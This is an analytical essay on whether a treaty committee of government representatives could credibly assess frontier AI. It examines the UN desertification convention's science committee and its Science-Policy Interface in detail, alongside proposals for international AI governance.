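# Can a treaty committee of government representatives assess frontier AI credibly? The UN desertification convention as a test case

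## Treaty science committees and the proposals for AI

The United Nations Convention to Combat Desertification (UNCCD) is a 1994 treaty on the loss of productive land in dry regions, and nearly every state belongs to it. Its members take scientific advice from a Committee on Science and Technology (CST) made up of government representatives. Some are soil scientists or agronomists by training, but on the committee they represent their states. Researchers have proposed several kinds of international agreement on advanced AI, and any of them would need a source of technical judgement. A committee of officials is one obvious candidate, because environmental treaties have used such committees since the 1990s. It is an open question whether one could assess the most capable AI systems credibly, and whether governments with conflicting interests would accept its findings.

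### Framework treaties and their institutions

A framework treaty sets general aims and standing institutions and leaves the detailed duties to later decisions or protocols, which are further treaties attached to the first. The category has no formal definition. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe how states first accept loosely specified obligations, then fill them in through protocols. The best-known of their examples is the climate convention. In 1992 governments agreed on the aim of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere without fixing how much each country should cut. The first binding national targets came five years later, in the Kyoto Protocol.

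The Conference of the Parties (COP), the periodic meeting of all the states that have joined a treaty, takes the treaty's decisions and fills in most of the details that the treaty leaves open. The UNCCD's COP meets roughly every second year, for a couple of weeks at most, with delegations from well over a hundred countries. Nobody can work through technical files in those conditions, so standing committees called subsidiary bodies prepare material and recommend decisions before or during the meeting. The COP is free to ignore their recommendations.

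Treaties have science committees mainly because a framework leaves open questions that only facts can settle. Under the Stockholm Convention, for example, states ban or restrict toxic chemicals that persist in the environment. The parties can add substances to the list, but somebody must first work out whether a substance persists, spreads and does harm. The CST has a less specific mandate. According to UNCCD's *Report on the assessment of how to organize international, interdisciplinary scientific advice* (2011), its purpose is to ensure that COP decisions rest on the most up-to-date scientific knowledge. Draft terms of reference circulated by the United Nations would have the committee answer the COP's requests for information and monitor developments in science and technology.

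Governments also have a bargaining reason to set up science committees. A government about to accept costly duties wants assurance that the others are arguing from the same facts, and it may want to help establish those facts. The wish to help probably explains why states put their own officials on the committees when they could have hired scientists.

### Research, testing, assessment and advice

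Discussions of "the science" behind a treaty tend to conflate four tasks. Research produces new findings. Testing measures a particular thing by a set procedure. Assessment is a structured judgement of what the existing evidence shows and how certain those conclusions are. Advice sets out a decision-maker's options and the probable results of each, and sometimes recommends an option.

An example from AI shows how testing, research, assessment and advice differ. Suppose a government institute puts several hundred questions about laboratory biology to an AI model, and the model gets most of them right. The institute has a test result, but it does not yet know whether the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, regards this gap as a central weakness of such tests. Righetti suggests a randomised trial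 with non-experts, which would be research. Assessment means weighing the quiz score, the trial and whatever else is known, and stating a level of confidence. Recommending whether treaty parties should put such models under stricter rules is advice, and the COP then decides.

Desertification scientists made a similar distinction. In 2009 the convention's first scientific conference called for an advisory mechanism that, according to the UNCCD report, should draw on existing findings and do no research of its own. Its advice was to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. For AI, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) went further and proposed giving the tasks to separate organisations. One would build expert consensus on risks and opportunities, a second would carry out safety research, and a third would set standards and perhaps monitor whether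 states and companies complied.

This separation means that a committee of officials could assess frontier AI without a laboratory or the computers to run a frontier model. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) likewise runs no climate research programme. Its writers work from published studies. Ho and colleagues count 234 scientists from 66 countries and some 14,000 papers behind a single report. But a committee can work this way only if somebody else has done the tests and will show it the results, which is a lot to assume with frontier AI.

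### Who sits on a committee

Members of international science bodies fall into three kinds, according to whose judgement they formally give. A government representative speaks for a state and can receive instructions from it. A government-nominated expert is proposed by a state but is expected to give a professional judgement. A personal-capacity expert, under the rules, represents no government, employer or institution. These categories do not determine a member's expertise or ties to a state. A representative may be a distinguished hydrologist, and a personal-capacity expert may draw a salary from a state university.

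The UNCCD has used two of the three kinds. Under UNCCD's *Article 24. Committee on Science and Technology*, the CST consists of "government representatives competent in the relevant fields of expertise". Under the same article, the parties nominate "independent experts" in writing to a roster, from which the COP can appoint temporary panels on particular subjects. UN Earthwatch's *The Committee on Science and Technology*, a profile drafted in 2000, calls the panel members "government-nominated experts". Both descriptions fit, because a state nominates the experts but Article 24 does not entitle that state to tell them what to conclude.

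The table compares the CST with five other bodies. SBSTA and SBSTTA are the science committees of the climate and biodiversity conventions. The IPCC has two rows because government delegates run the panel while scientists write its reports. Founding texts rarely cover pay or dismissal (Article 24 covers neither), so the last two columns give the usual practice.

| Body | Kind of member | Who chooses | Who may instruct | Who pays | Who can remove |
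|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CST (desertification) | Government representative | Own government | Own government | Own government | Own government |
| SBSTA (climate) | Government representative | Own government | Own government | Own government | Own government |
| SBSTTA (biodiversity) | Government representative | Own government | Own government | Own government | Own government |
| IPCC, the panel | Government representative | Own government | Own government | Own government | Own government |
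| IPCC, report authors | Mostly government-nominated expert | The IPCC's elected bureau, from nominations | Nobody | Usual employer | No single government |
| Stockholm Convention review committee | Government-nominated expert | A government proposes, the COP appoints | Nobody, formally | Usual employer, often a public agency | Nominating government proposes any successor |
| UN AI Panel | Personal-capacity expert | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Nobody | Usual employer | No single government |

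The first three rows match because the drafters copied. The climate and biodiversity conventions date from 1992. When the desertification talks stuck on the question of a science body in June 1994, their chair proposed a committee along the lines of Article 9 of the climate convention, which creates SBSTA. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN environmental negotiations, recorded the proposal at the time. So a committee of officials was more or less the standard design for framework treaties of that decade. Diplomats who drafted an AI convention from the same template could end up with one without anybody having argued for it.

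Unlike the four treaty committees in the table, the IPCC is not part of any treaty. Governments set it up in 1988, four years before the climate convention existed. Its reports go to SBSTA, where officials negotiate over what the parties should conclude from them. The climate regime therefore has one body to write assessments and another to handle them politically.

### Frontier AI and the interests of states

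Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The phrase reached a wide diplomatic audience in November 2023, when Britain held a summit on the subject at Bletchley Park. Ho and colleagues remarked that year that models at the frontier twelve months earlier were already outdated and widely available. Unlike a chemical, which stays the same, an AI model will have had several successors by the end of a three-year committee study.

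States disagree about dryland science too, but an assessment of frontier AI would affect their interests more directly. If an international body found a capability dangerous, the natural response would be to restrict who may have it. The countries that developed it would still have the technology, while others could lose access to something useful for medicine or farming. A finding that the risks were small would help the developers sell their systems. Countries without frontier companies therefore have reason to want benefits assessed alongside risks. Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, whose work Scholefield and colleagues summarise, recommended this for a UN panel so that it would attract as many member states as possible.

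Military rivalry creates a different problem, because an honest account of what a system can do, in cyberattack for example, also gives opponents intelligence. Ho and colleagues expected some states to fear that international inspections would expose their secrets, and to suspect others of secretly violating any agreement. A government that believes it is ahead may resist any finding that could justify a limit, while one that is behind may welcome the same finding for reasons unrelated to safety.

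The states where AI companies have their headquarters gain tax revenue and strategic advantage from them, and also hold most of the legal power to compel them to grant access. According to research that Scholefield and colleagues cite, government testing institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own jurisdiction. A host state could then supply the evidence that others use to judge its industry.

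The United States and China are both developers and hosts, as well as military rivals. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, put this mildly in a speech on 10 November 2026: "our interests will not always coincide" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The disagreement extends beyond these two countries. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for a global compact on AI, and Deccan Herald noted that this conflicted with Washington's refusal to let international bodies assert centralised control.

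These interests partly overlap. No government gains from a system that its own developers cannot control, and Ho and colleagues thought the major powers might turn out to share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. A common assessment has a chance of succeeding only where interests overlap, and governments would have to learn how far they do partly through the assessment itself.

### Proposals that would need a science body

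The fullest early design is the Commission on Frontier AI, one of the four institutions that Ho and colleagues sketched in 2023. It would be an intergovernmental body that convenes experts to assess matters such as the dual-use capabilities of advanced systems, the distribution of AI's benefits and the effect of regulation on innovation. Ho and colleagues took the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart IPBES and the scientific panel on the ozone layer as possible models. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose systems the commission would have assessed.

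Their discussion of staffing is mostly discouraging for a committee of officials. They wrote that the commission would benefit from, and might require, a clear buffer between the experts who formed the consensus and the policymakers who acted for their states. They wanted broad geographic representation in the main decision-making bodies and a predominance of scientists in the working groups. They worried even about the IPCC's arrangement, in which states nominate the experts. Climate science is an established discipline whose standards help limit political influence, but they saw no equally robust discipline for the risks of advanced AI. They concluded that the aim was worthwhile in most circumstances, but that a commission seeking broad political representation might fail to build a scientific consensus. Smaller and less formal advisory panels might suit the pace of the technology better.

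The literature was thin in 2023 but has since grown, and by January 2025 an international report on AI safety had contributors from 33 countries. That report came out of the Bletchley summit, where governments agreed, as Quartz reported, to convene a global expert panel inspired by the UN's climate panel. The worry about politics is less dated, because government representatives still take instructions from their governments, however much the research improves.

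A second group of proposals starts from the treaty. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour a framework convention on AI because they fear that separate treaties would fragment the law. According to Scholefield and colleagues, they see an advantage in making obligations more or less specific depending on political will and technical certainty. They also recognise that a convention could be too broad to be effective, and would list the intended protocols at the outset, with timetables for negotiating them. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues have proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges with nine possible protocols. They would also prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate controls exist. This prohibition could not be applied until somebody decided which systems exceeded that level, so the convention would depend heavily on whoever made that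 assessment.

Conditional safety treaties would put even more weight on technical judgement. Scholefield and colleagues recommend one that would set a threshold of computing power. Any developer training a model above it would have to undergo rigorous audits of the model, the company's information security and its risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would supervise the audits and could halt development if the risks were unacceptable.

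Such a treaty would need continuing scientific advice to set its threshold and keep it current. Computing power used in training is measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable, but this is only an observed pattern, and better algorithms keep lowering the number needed for a given ability. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare set the threshold at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. They also differ on how often to revise it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have the parties meet at least once a year to do so, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think a revision every couple of months may be necessary. The CST meets in conjunction with the ordinary sessions of its COP. On that schedule, an AI threshold could stay out of date for most of two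 years unless the COP let a smaller body adjust it between sessions.

Under the conditional treaty, the decisive findings would come from safety institutes. These are mostly public bodies, so people employed by governments would make the judgements, as they do in the CST, although they would be technical staff with direct access to the models rather than conference delegates. But each institute would mainly examine its own country's companies, and the scheme would work only if the others recognised the results. It is unclear whether the United States would accept a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese model was safe, or whether China would accept an American institute's finding about an American model. Moving the judgement from a committee to a network of institutes does not remove this difficulty.

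Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, and separately Huw Roberts and colleagues, consider new international agreements or institutions infeasible in the near term because the major powers are rivals and negotiation and ratification are slow. They would instead strengthen the existing patchwork of summits, standards bodies and voluntary commitments.

### What exists in December 2026

No treaty on frontier AI exists today, so there is no treaty science committee for it. The UN AI Panel consists of 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 to serve in a personal capacity, and it is not attached to any treaty.

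The nearest legal instrument is the convention on AI, human rights and democracy that the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Article 23 establishes a Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' representatives, whose tasks include helping the parties exchange information on significant legal, policy and technological developments. The convention provides for no scientific committee, roster of experts or assessment panel. It also has a different purpose, since it covers all kinds of AI systems for their effects on rights and democratic institutions, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

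The United States and China agreed to establish a dialogue on AI around the time their presidents met in Washington in late September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported as the summit closed that the meeting had produced no formal AI agreement. But late that night, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a channel for reporting incidents and regular talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave a matching account from the Chinese side. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it remained unclear what would count as an incident and what kind of notice each side would give.

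In his November speech, Bessent added that the two governments expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. That is the closest the dialogue has come to shared technical work, but two governments can use identical test methods and still reach opposite judgements about what a score means, or keep their scores to themselves. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would be a rule of conduct, which the governments could adopt without agreeing on what the systems can do.

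Wider groups of states have been wary of new institutions. In September 2026 all the G20 members, including China and Russia, backed an American approach of preferring existing regulators to new AI watchdogs. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) stressed that large differences over oversight and safety remained. The G20 position does not strictly exclude an assessment body, since such a body would not regulate anyone.

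Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), a statement by Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 30 November, calls for agreement on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks; and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. The third guardrail is the closest to assessment, but it concerns checks on companies. Burnham did not specify who would appoint the independent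 experts, and he proposed no joint body to assess the evidence for the signatory governments.

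## Representing a government: the desertification committee in law and practice

### The rules of 1997

The members of the UNCCD agreed the CST's terms of reference in decision 15/COP.1 at their first COP, in Rome in 1997. Article 24 of the treaty had already fixed who would sit on the committee and left most of the rest to that meeting. Any party may take part, and the treaty now has 197 parties, so the full committee can be very large. The committee as a whole has to span several disciplines. Article 24 requires the representatives to be competent in relevant fields, but the terms of reference contain no test of competence, so each government judges that for itself.

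The committee must collect, analyse and assess information on developments in science and technology, and report on what it means for the treaty. But it acts at the COP's request, and most of its other functions are to make recommendations, for example on research priorities, indicators of land degradation or whether to convene experts. The terms assign nobody to write an assessment, and delegates who meet for a few days every other year (three days for the tenth session, in 2011) could hardly write one themselves.

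A Bureau does the committee's work between sessions. The COP elects its chair and the committee elects the vice-chairs, none of whom may serve more than two consecutive terms. Under the terms of reference, the Bureau should have a fair geographical spread and enough members from affected countries, particularly in Africa. In practice it has five members. They too are officials, and they have since gained considerable power over the treaty's science.

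The drafters expected outside expertise to come from ad hoc panels, which the COP can appoint from the roster. Each panel has at most twelve members, and no more than three panels may run at once. A party can put somebody on the roster simply by nominating them, with no check on quality, and can withdraw the name at any time. That gives a government some influence over people whom the treaty calls independent.

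Once a panel was at work, however, the officials on the CST could not amend its text. A panel reports to the COP through the CST, which may comment on the report and base recommendations on it. Both the report and the committee's results are public, so anyone could compare the experts' findings with what the officials made of them.

Early work on how to measure progress against desertification shows how a request becomes a decision. The treaty's secretariat had started informal work on indicators before 1997. In Rome the COP appointed a panel of ten experts to steer that work and asked them to report to the CST's next session. Delegates there would discuss the report and negotiate a draft decision, which the COP could then adopt, change or drop. Any step that commits the parties must wait for a session of the COP. Governments also chose the subjects. For its second session the committee had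 to study traditional knowledge in depth, and the COP invited reports on it of no more than five pages.

### Early attempts to bring in scientists

The parties later tried a longer-lived Group of Experts, which served from 2001 to 2007, and then a series of scientific conferences. None of these did much for the convention in the short run, according to Akhtar-Schuster, Amiraslani and colleagues (2016), in *Designing a new science-policy communication mechanism*. They trace this to the treaty's requirement that the committee consist of government representatives. Such a committee depends heavily on outside scientists, and the UNCCD had no efficient way of reaching them.

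They rely on a 2009 article by the geographer Alan Grainger to explain why the earlier mechanisms disappointed. Parties gave regional representation priority over scientific competence when they chose experts. Money was short, and communication within the convention was poor. Grainger also pointed out that the advisers answered only to the UNCCD and that no outside scientists peer-reviewed their work. The parties had attended to the advisers' legitimacy but neglected their credibility, as the field usually uses those terms.

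Others had also complained. Ortiz and Tang reviewed the convention's management for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit in 2005, and Bauer and Stringer published a study of the role of science in desertification policy in 2009. Akhtar-Schuster and colleagues credit these works, together with Grainger's, with pushing the COP to act. But Grainger and Stringer both co-wrote the 2016 account, as did every member of the group that designed the remedy. Much of the published case against the old system therefore comes from a small circle of people with their own design to defend. Their factual claims about the institutions are easy to check against the treaty's documents, but how they rank the causes is harder to verify.

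The conferences grew out of a 2007 decision to run the CST's sessions mostly in the style of a scientific meeting. The first, held in Buenos Aires from 22 to 24 September 2009 (UNCCD, 2011), brought scientists and delegates together on a theme chosen by the CST. But a conference has no continuing responsibility for telling governments what the evidence as a whole shows, and the Buenos Aires conference called for an advisory mechanism.

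The COP responded the same year by having the CST study how the convention could get better scientific advice. The committee consulted widely on four options: relying on existing scientific networks, setting up a new network, turning to an existing intergovernmental body such as the IPCC or IPBES (the latter was still taking shape), or creating a new intergovernmental panel on land and soil. The officials failed to agree. The options differed in who would control and pay for the advice, so the officials probably had plenty to disagree about besides science. In 2011 the COP took the task from the committee and gave it to a working group of twelve scientists.

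### The working group's design

The CST Bureau gave the working group eleven components of an advisory system to examine, including its mandate, legal status, membership and outputs. The scientists compared the options for each component separately and then fitted the preferred ones together. Their most important choice was whether the CST would keep setting the rules for the forum where scientists and officials would meet, or whether representatives of the convention and of an independent scientific group would manage it jointly.

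They preferred joint management, partly because scientists had faced political constraints under the earlier arrangements. They also drew on the theoretical model of a "boundary organisation", in which a small group of scientists and policymakers negotiates how to put scientific knowledge into usable form, and each side remains answerable to its own community. The UNCCD's advisers had answered only to the convention, so on this view the scientists needed the backing of their own institution.

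The resulting plan had three parts. A Science-Policy Interface (SPI) would bring officials and scientists together to identify what knowledge the convention needed, discuss the available evidence and pass reports and advice to the CST. An Independent Non-Governmental Group of Scientists, which would choose its members for their scientific standing, would write the global assessments, have them peer reviewed and deliver them to the SPI. Regional hubs would collect knowledge that rarely appears in international journals, including local and traditional knowledge, and each region would decide how to set up its hub.

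To find out which scientists the independent group would need, the working group counted the disciplines of people already publishing on the subject. The 140 papers it examined with "desertification" in their titles, published between 1977 and 2012, had authors from 19 disciplines. A second sample of 165 papers, from the 2008 to 2011 volumes of the journal *Land Degradation and Development*, had authors from 18. After merging the lists and adding four fields at its own discretion, the group had 23 disciplines, from agronomy to zoology. The 1,767 roster members whose specialities it checked covered 16 of the 23.

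The count also gave the group a reason to reject borrowing another treaty's scientists. Agronomy, geography, environmental management, soil science and ecology supplied 62 per cent of the authors in the land degradation sample. In 60 papers on biodiversity, 69 per cent of the authors came from biology, plant science, ecology and zoology. Soil science was absent from the biodiversity and ecosystem samples. The IPCC had published its authors' departments for only one of its three working groups, so for climate the group instead assigned the chapters of the IPCC's 2007 report to disciplines. Atmospheric science alone accounted for 32 per cent.

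This is a sensible way to start, but it proves less than the group wanted. Counting authors cannot reveal a discipline that should contribute but does not. The group had to add anthropology and medicine from the convention's roster because its own method had not identified them. The present make-up of the IPCC and IPBES also does not settle whether either could recruit soil scientists if governments asked for a land assessment. The study does establish that knowledge about dryland degradation is scattered across many fields, and that a dozen people from a roster could not have covered it.

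At the eleventh COP, in Windhoek in September 2013, the parties created the SPI and funded it from the convention's core budget. They only "encouraged" the other two parts. Akhtar-Schuster and colleagues defend this by arguing that only scientists can found an independent group of scientists. That is reasonable, but the founders would have had to take a financial risk before the UNCCD awarded them any contracts. Scientists also had little experience of organising this way. They were generally happy to sit on UN panels but much less willing than campaigning organisations to act internationally on their own.

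The convention therefore gained the SPI as a meeting place, but not the independent group that was meant to write assessments for it. When the SPI first met, in Bonn in June 2014, it had the five Bureau members, ten scientists picked by the Bureau after an open call, five more nominated by the regions, and three observers. The CST's chair and a scientist led it together. Without the independent group, the SPI has had to take the lead in preparing assessments. The officials who receive the convention's scientific reports therefore sit in the group responsible for them, which the working group's division of labour would have avoided.

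### The Science-Policy Interface today

The COP adjusted the SPI's mandate in 2017, 2019 and 2022, and made the SPI a standing body in December 2024 (decision 20/COP.16). UNCCD's *Preparations for the future functioning of the Science-Policy Interface* (2026) describes its current membership of 30: the five elected officers of the CST Bureau, fifteen independent scientists, five early-career scientists, and five scientists nominated by the UN's regional groups, one each. All the scientists, including the regional nominees, now come through the same open call. Five observers also attend, four from international organisations and one from civil society.

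Officials hold only a sixth of the seats, but the Bureau chooses twenty of the other members. In 2025 it received 106 applications from 49 countries, ranked them at two meetings in April and picked nine newcomers. It also invited scientists who had contributed actively to earlier reports to stay on. The main criteria were scientific expertise and impact, and experience of working between science and policy, with a balance of regions, sexes, disciplines and career stages where possible.

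This is a clear improvement on a roster that any government could fill, but geography still counts. Of the nine people chosen, two came from each of four regions and one from the group of western states. An even spread is compatible with high standards when there are more than a hundred applicants, and the Bureau noted the overall quality of the field. Still, a scientist needs the approval of five government representatives to get a seat, and judging how much region mattered would require the names of the 97 or so applicants they turned down.

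The 2024 decision also changed the SPI's work. From 2027, its programmes run for four years instead of two. Its main products will be flagship reports such as the *Global Land Outlook*, each with a summary for policymakers that the CST must approve. It will also produce fast-track assessments, shorter information products and advice in response to urgent requests. The COP left the detailed procedures to the CST Bureau and the secretariat. The SPI tested drafts of these procedures in 2025 and 2026, which UNCCD (2026) describes as "learn-by-doing". One trial was a fast-track assessment on controlling the sources of sand and dust storms, for which the SPI enlisted France's scientific committee on desertification.

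By June 2026 the Bureau had endorsed a fairly light version of approval. The CST would discuss a flagship report together with a draft decision and negotiate the recommendations line by line. The Bureau could revise the procedures with experience and, as an exception, would choose the subject of the next *Global Land Outlook* itself. A month later the secretariat circulated a similar text. UNCCD's *Draft decisions for consideration at the seventeenth session* (2026) would have had the COP simply acknowledge the procedures and ask the Bureau to apply and refine them, but the parties wanted considerably more control.

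### What the parties adopted in August 2026

The seventeenth COP met in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia, from 17 to 28 August. When the CST opened, Russia objected to the agenda item on the SPI's results for 2025 and 2026. It did so because it opposed a Ukrainian expert's participation in the SPI, according to *Summary of the Seventeenth Session of the Conference of the Parties*, a report for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (Benoni, Calabretta and colleagues, 2026). Russia offered to lift its objection if a Russian expert could join a separate working group on the convention's future strategy. Ukraine replied that the Bureau selects the SPI's independent scientists on merit through a global call, and that the region was still discussing the Russian nominee.

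Russia withdrew its objection on the last day, citing progress on the strategy group. By then the delegates had no time to negotiate the recommendations that the secretariat had drafted from the SPI's work, so they settled for one operative paragraph. In the decision, UNCCD's *Activities of the Science-Policy Interface* (2026), the COP invites "Parties that wish to do so" to consider the group's information and conclusions, as appropriate and in line with national circumstances. The reported dispute was about seats for the two countries' experts, not about any finding on land, but it deprived the scientists of nearly all the formal attention their two years of work might have received.

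The parties made more progress on the rules for the future. They spent several days on three tables of procedures and argued mostly about who would control them. Brazil insisted that governments, not the Bureau, should decide the subjects of flagship reports and any later changes to the procedures. Other participants saw a practical problem, because the full committee can approve requests only every two years, while the Bureau works between sessions.

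Approval of the summaries caused more trouble. According to Benoni and colleagues, some parties wanted governments to approve everything the SPI produced. Supporters expected its reports to gain visibility, political weight and regional balance. Opponents replied that the SPI is not an intergovernmental body and that negotiation would destroy its ability to answer quickly. Some delegations also worried about the expense, fearing that approval would require special sessions of the CST on the scale of those that the IPCC and IPBES hold. Proposals ranged from abolishing the summaries to letting the Bureau approve them.

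The compromise appears in UNCCD's *Procedures and technical support for the future functioning of the Science-Policy Interface* (2026), which the CST forwarded and the COP adopted. During its regular sessions, the CST will negotiate the summary of each flagship report line by line and approve it by consensus. It will not approve fast-track assessments, information products or advice. These go to governments for information only, and each must be labelled with its status.

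The table compares these products with the ad hoc panels of 1997. The Global Mechanism is the convention's finance arm.

| Product | Who can ask for it | Who writes it | What the CST may do with it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc panel report (1997 rules) | The COP | Up to twelve experts from the roster | Comment, but not amend | Until the next COP at the earliest |
| Summary of a flagship report (2026 rules) | Parties propose subjects, the CST considers them | SPI authors, with the secretariat's support | Negotiate every line and approve by consensus | About four years |
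| Fast-track assessment (2026 rules) | The bureaux of the COP and its two committees, the secretariat or the Global Mechanism | The SPI, with outside experts if necessary | Receive it for information | Agreed for each request |
| Advice (2026 rules) | The same bodies | The SPI | No approval | Days or weeks |

Officials have gained power in one respect since 1997. The old rules let them comment on an expert panel's report but forbade them to change its text. The new rules make them joint editors of the only part of a flagship report that most ministers are likely to read. The SPI still has more freedom in its fast-track work, although the body that requests an assessment also reviews the draft. Fast-track products carry no authority under the convention.

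The adopted text is not quite consistent about what must be approved line by line. One passage provides for line-by-line negotiation of the whole summary. Another, carried over from the Bureau's draft, applies line-by-line discussion to the recommendations, within the accompanying decision. The difference matters because negotiating the whole summary would cover its findings, which are supposed to report evidence, as well as its recommendations, which are political choices. The committee may have to settle the point when it negotiates its first summary, though the procedures are "initial" and it can update them in each cycle.

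That first summary will be negotiated at the nineteenth session of the CST, which on the usual schedule would meet in 2030. The COP itself chose the subject of the fourth *Global Land Outlook*, which will be a global assessment of land degradation, desertification and drought. The SPI will draft an outline for the treaty's implementation committee to consider in 2027, and the CST will consider a revised version for approval in 2028. Meanwhile, the secretariat will estimate the cost of negotiating summaries of different lengths over one to five days.

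The parties also tightened their control over staff and money. An external technical support unit might help produce the report, and a feasibility study estimated that it would need at least eight full-time posts, half financed by the host country and half supplied in kind by the institutions involved. This could give one government or institute considerable influence. Under the adopted decision, nobody may host the unit until the COP has explicitly agreed its terms of reference, and donors to the SPI may not earmark donations in ways that influence scientific priorities or conclusions. The final text also replaced the June draft's one-month deadline for answering requests for fast-track work with "as soon as possible".

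UNCCD's *Work programme for the Science-Policy Interface for the 2027–2030 quadrennium* (2026) still leaves some flexibility, because the COP adopted the programme provisionally and the Bureau is to update it. For the next two years the Bureau has a chair from Kenya and vice-chairs from China, Honduras and Germany. When the session ended, the Central and Eastern European group, which includes both Russia and Ukraine, had not filled the last seat.

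### How much the staffing explains

Critics of the CST tend to start with its membership, and they have a reasonable case. Government representatives had to rely on others to write assessments. They preferred advisers who represented regions to those whom other scientists rated highly. When they had to choose a better system, they deadlocked, and twelve scientists then produced a design in about two years. Akhtar-Schuster and colleagues add that scientists lose some autonomy when they come to see themselves as representatives of their governments.

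The climate convention fits this explanation poorly. SBSTA, its science committee, has the same kind of members as the CST, yet it has never lacked assessments, because it can use the IPCC's. A committee of officials evidently doesn't need its own authors if another body supplies the reports. The CST had no such body for its first seventeen years. The comparison is imperfect, since climate change also attracted far more money and political attention than dryland farming. Still, it suggests that lacking an assessment body hurt the CST more than having officials as members did.

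Land degradation was also difficult to assess. The treaty defines desertification as land degradation in arid, semi-arid and dry sub-humid areas, from causes that include climate and human activity. Many scientists who study degraded land define it differently or reject the concept, and the UNCCD tended to rely on the relatively small number who accepted the official definition. A panel of independent experts would have faced the same disagreement and drawn on the same 23 disciplines. But governments are partly to blame, because they wrote the definition into the treaty, where scientists cannot revise it.

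Scientists had little influence in this field even before the CST, a committee of officials, could limit it. While governments were negotiating the convention in 1993 and 1994, the UN appointed a scientific panel to advise them. Research that Akhtar-Schuster and colleagues cite found that this panel had less influence on the treaty text than campaigning organisations did. Those organisations had proposed the treaty's participatory approach, which works through regional, subregional and national action programmes. Governments may have regarded desertification as a problem of poverty and aid, on which soil scientists had no special claim to be heard.

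Shortage of money is easier to document. In 2007 the parties could not agree on a budget at their regular COP, so they had to hold an extraordinary session in New York. The SPI planned three in-person meetings for 2025 and 2026 but could afford only one, in June 2025. Its members made up for some of the loss with smaller meetings and video calls. UNCCD reports that they completed their tasks, but a group with thirty members in many countries cannot do its best work that way. The shortage affected a body made up mostly of scientists, so it cannot simply result from filling a committee with officials. It does depend on governments, though, because they set the budget and decide how much to give voluntarily.

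Conflict between richer and poorer countries arises throughout the convention's work and is the hardest factor to separate from the rest. At Ulaanbaatar developing countries asked repeatedly for finance and technology, and pointed to an annual funding gap of 278 billion dollars. The CST spent part of its time on whether different groups of countries have different duties to share knowledge and technology, and postponed that decision until 2028. Such disputes take up time that a science committee might spend on evidence, but the same governments would have brought them to the COP if the CST had never existed. The slow arrival of funding also suggests that donors gave the convention low priority. The Global Environment Facility, the main international fund for such treaties, became a financial mechanism of the convention only in 2003, nine years after governments adopted the text.

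The creation of the SPI is a rough test of these explanations, because it changed who prepared the reports and left most other things as they were. Under the old system, the convention struggled to obtain usable science. Since 2014 it has had a regular group to produce it, and by 2025 more than a hundred scientists were competing for places. This is only weak evidence that government staffing had restricted the supply of usable science, because the SPI also brought core funding and a permanent forum, and either might have helped the old committee.

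How governments use the reports has changed much less. For example, the UN University wrote a guide to planning for aridity and drought, an SPI member helped to present it at Ulaanbaatar, and several delegations praised it. The contact group then could not agree on whether the decision could mention other environmental treaties, including one to which a delegation did not belong, and the parties deferred the item to the next COP. Benoni and colleagues report no dispute over the guide's account of aridity.

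Replacing the officials on the CST with independent scientists might not have prevented this or Russia's objection. The COP would still have consisted of governments, and a state that can block an item there can hold up a report without a representative on the CST. At the same session, the United States used the COP plenary to object to agenda items on gender, civil society and cooperation between treaties.

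## Credibility, legitimacy and acceptance

At Ulaanbaatar, governments delayed scientific work even though no one reported that they disputed its findings. They evidently wanted something besides accuracy. Researchers who study such cases mostly use a vocabulary from Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002). *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* developed it by comparing how people used scientific information in water management, farming, fisheries and seasonal forecasting. The paper argues that information affects decisions only if the people concerned find it relevant, credible and legitimate.

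### Three judgements by an audience

Relevance, which Cash and colleagues call salience, is how closely information bears on a decision someone faces. A farmer needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall, and needs the forecast before planting. Credibility is whether an audience thinks the information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Legitimacy is whether the audience thinks the process was unbiased and fair, and took the audience's values and circumstances into account.

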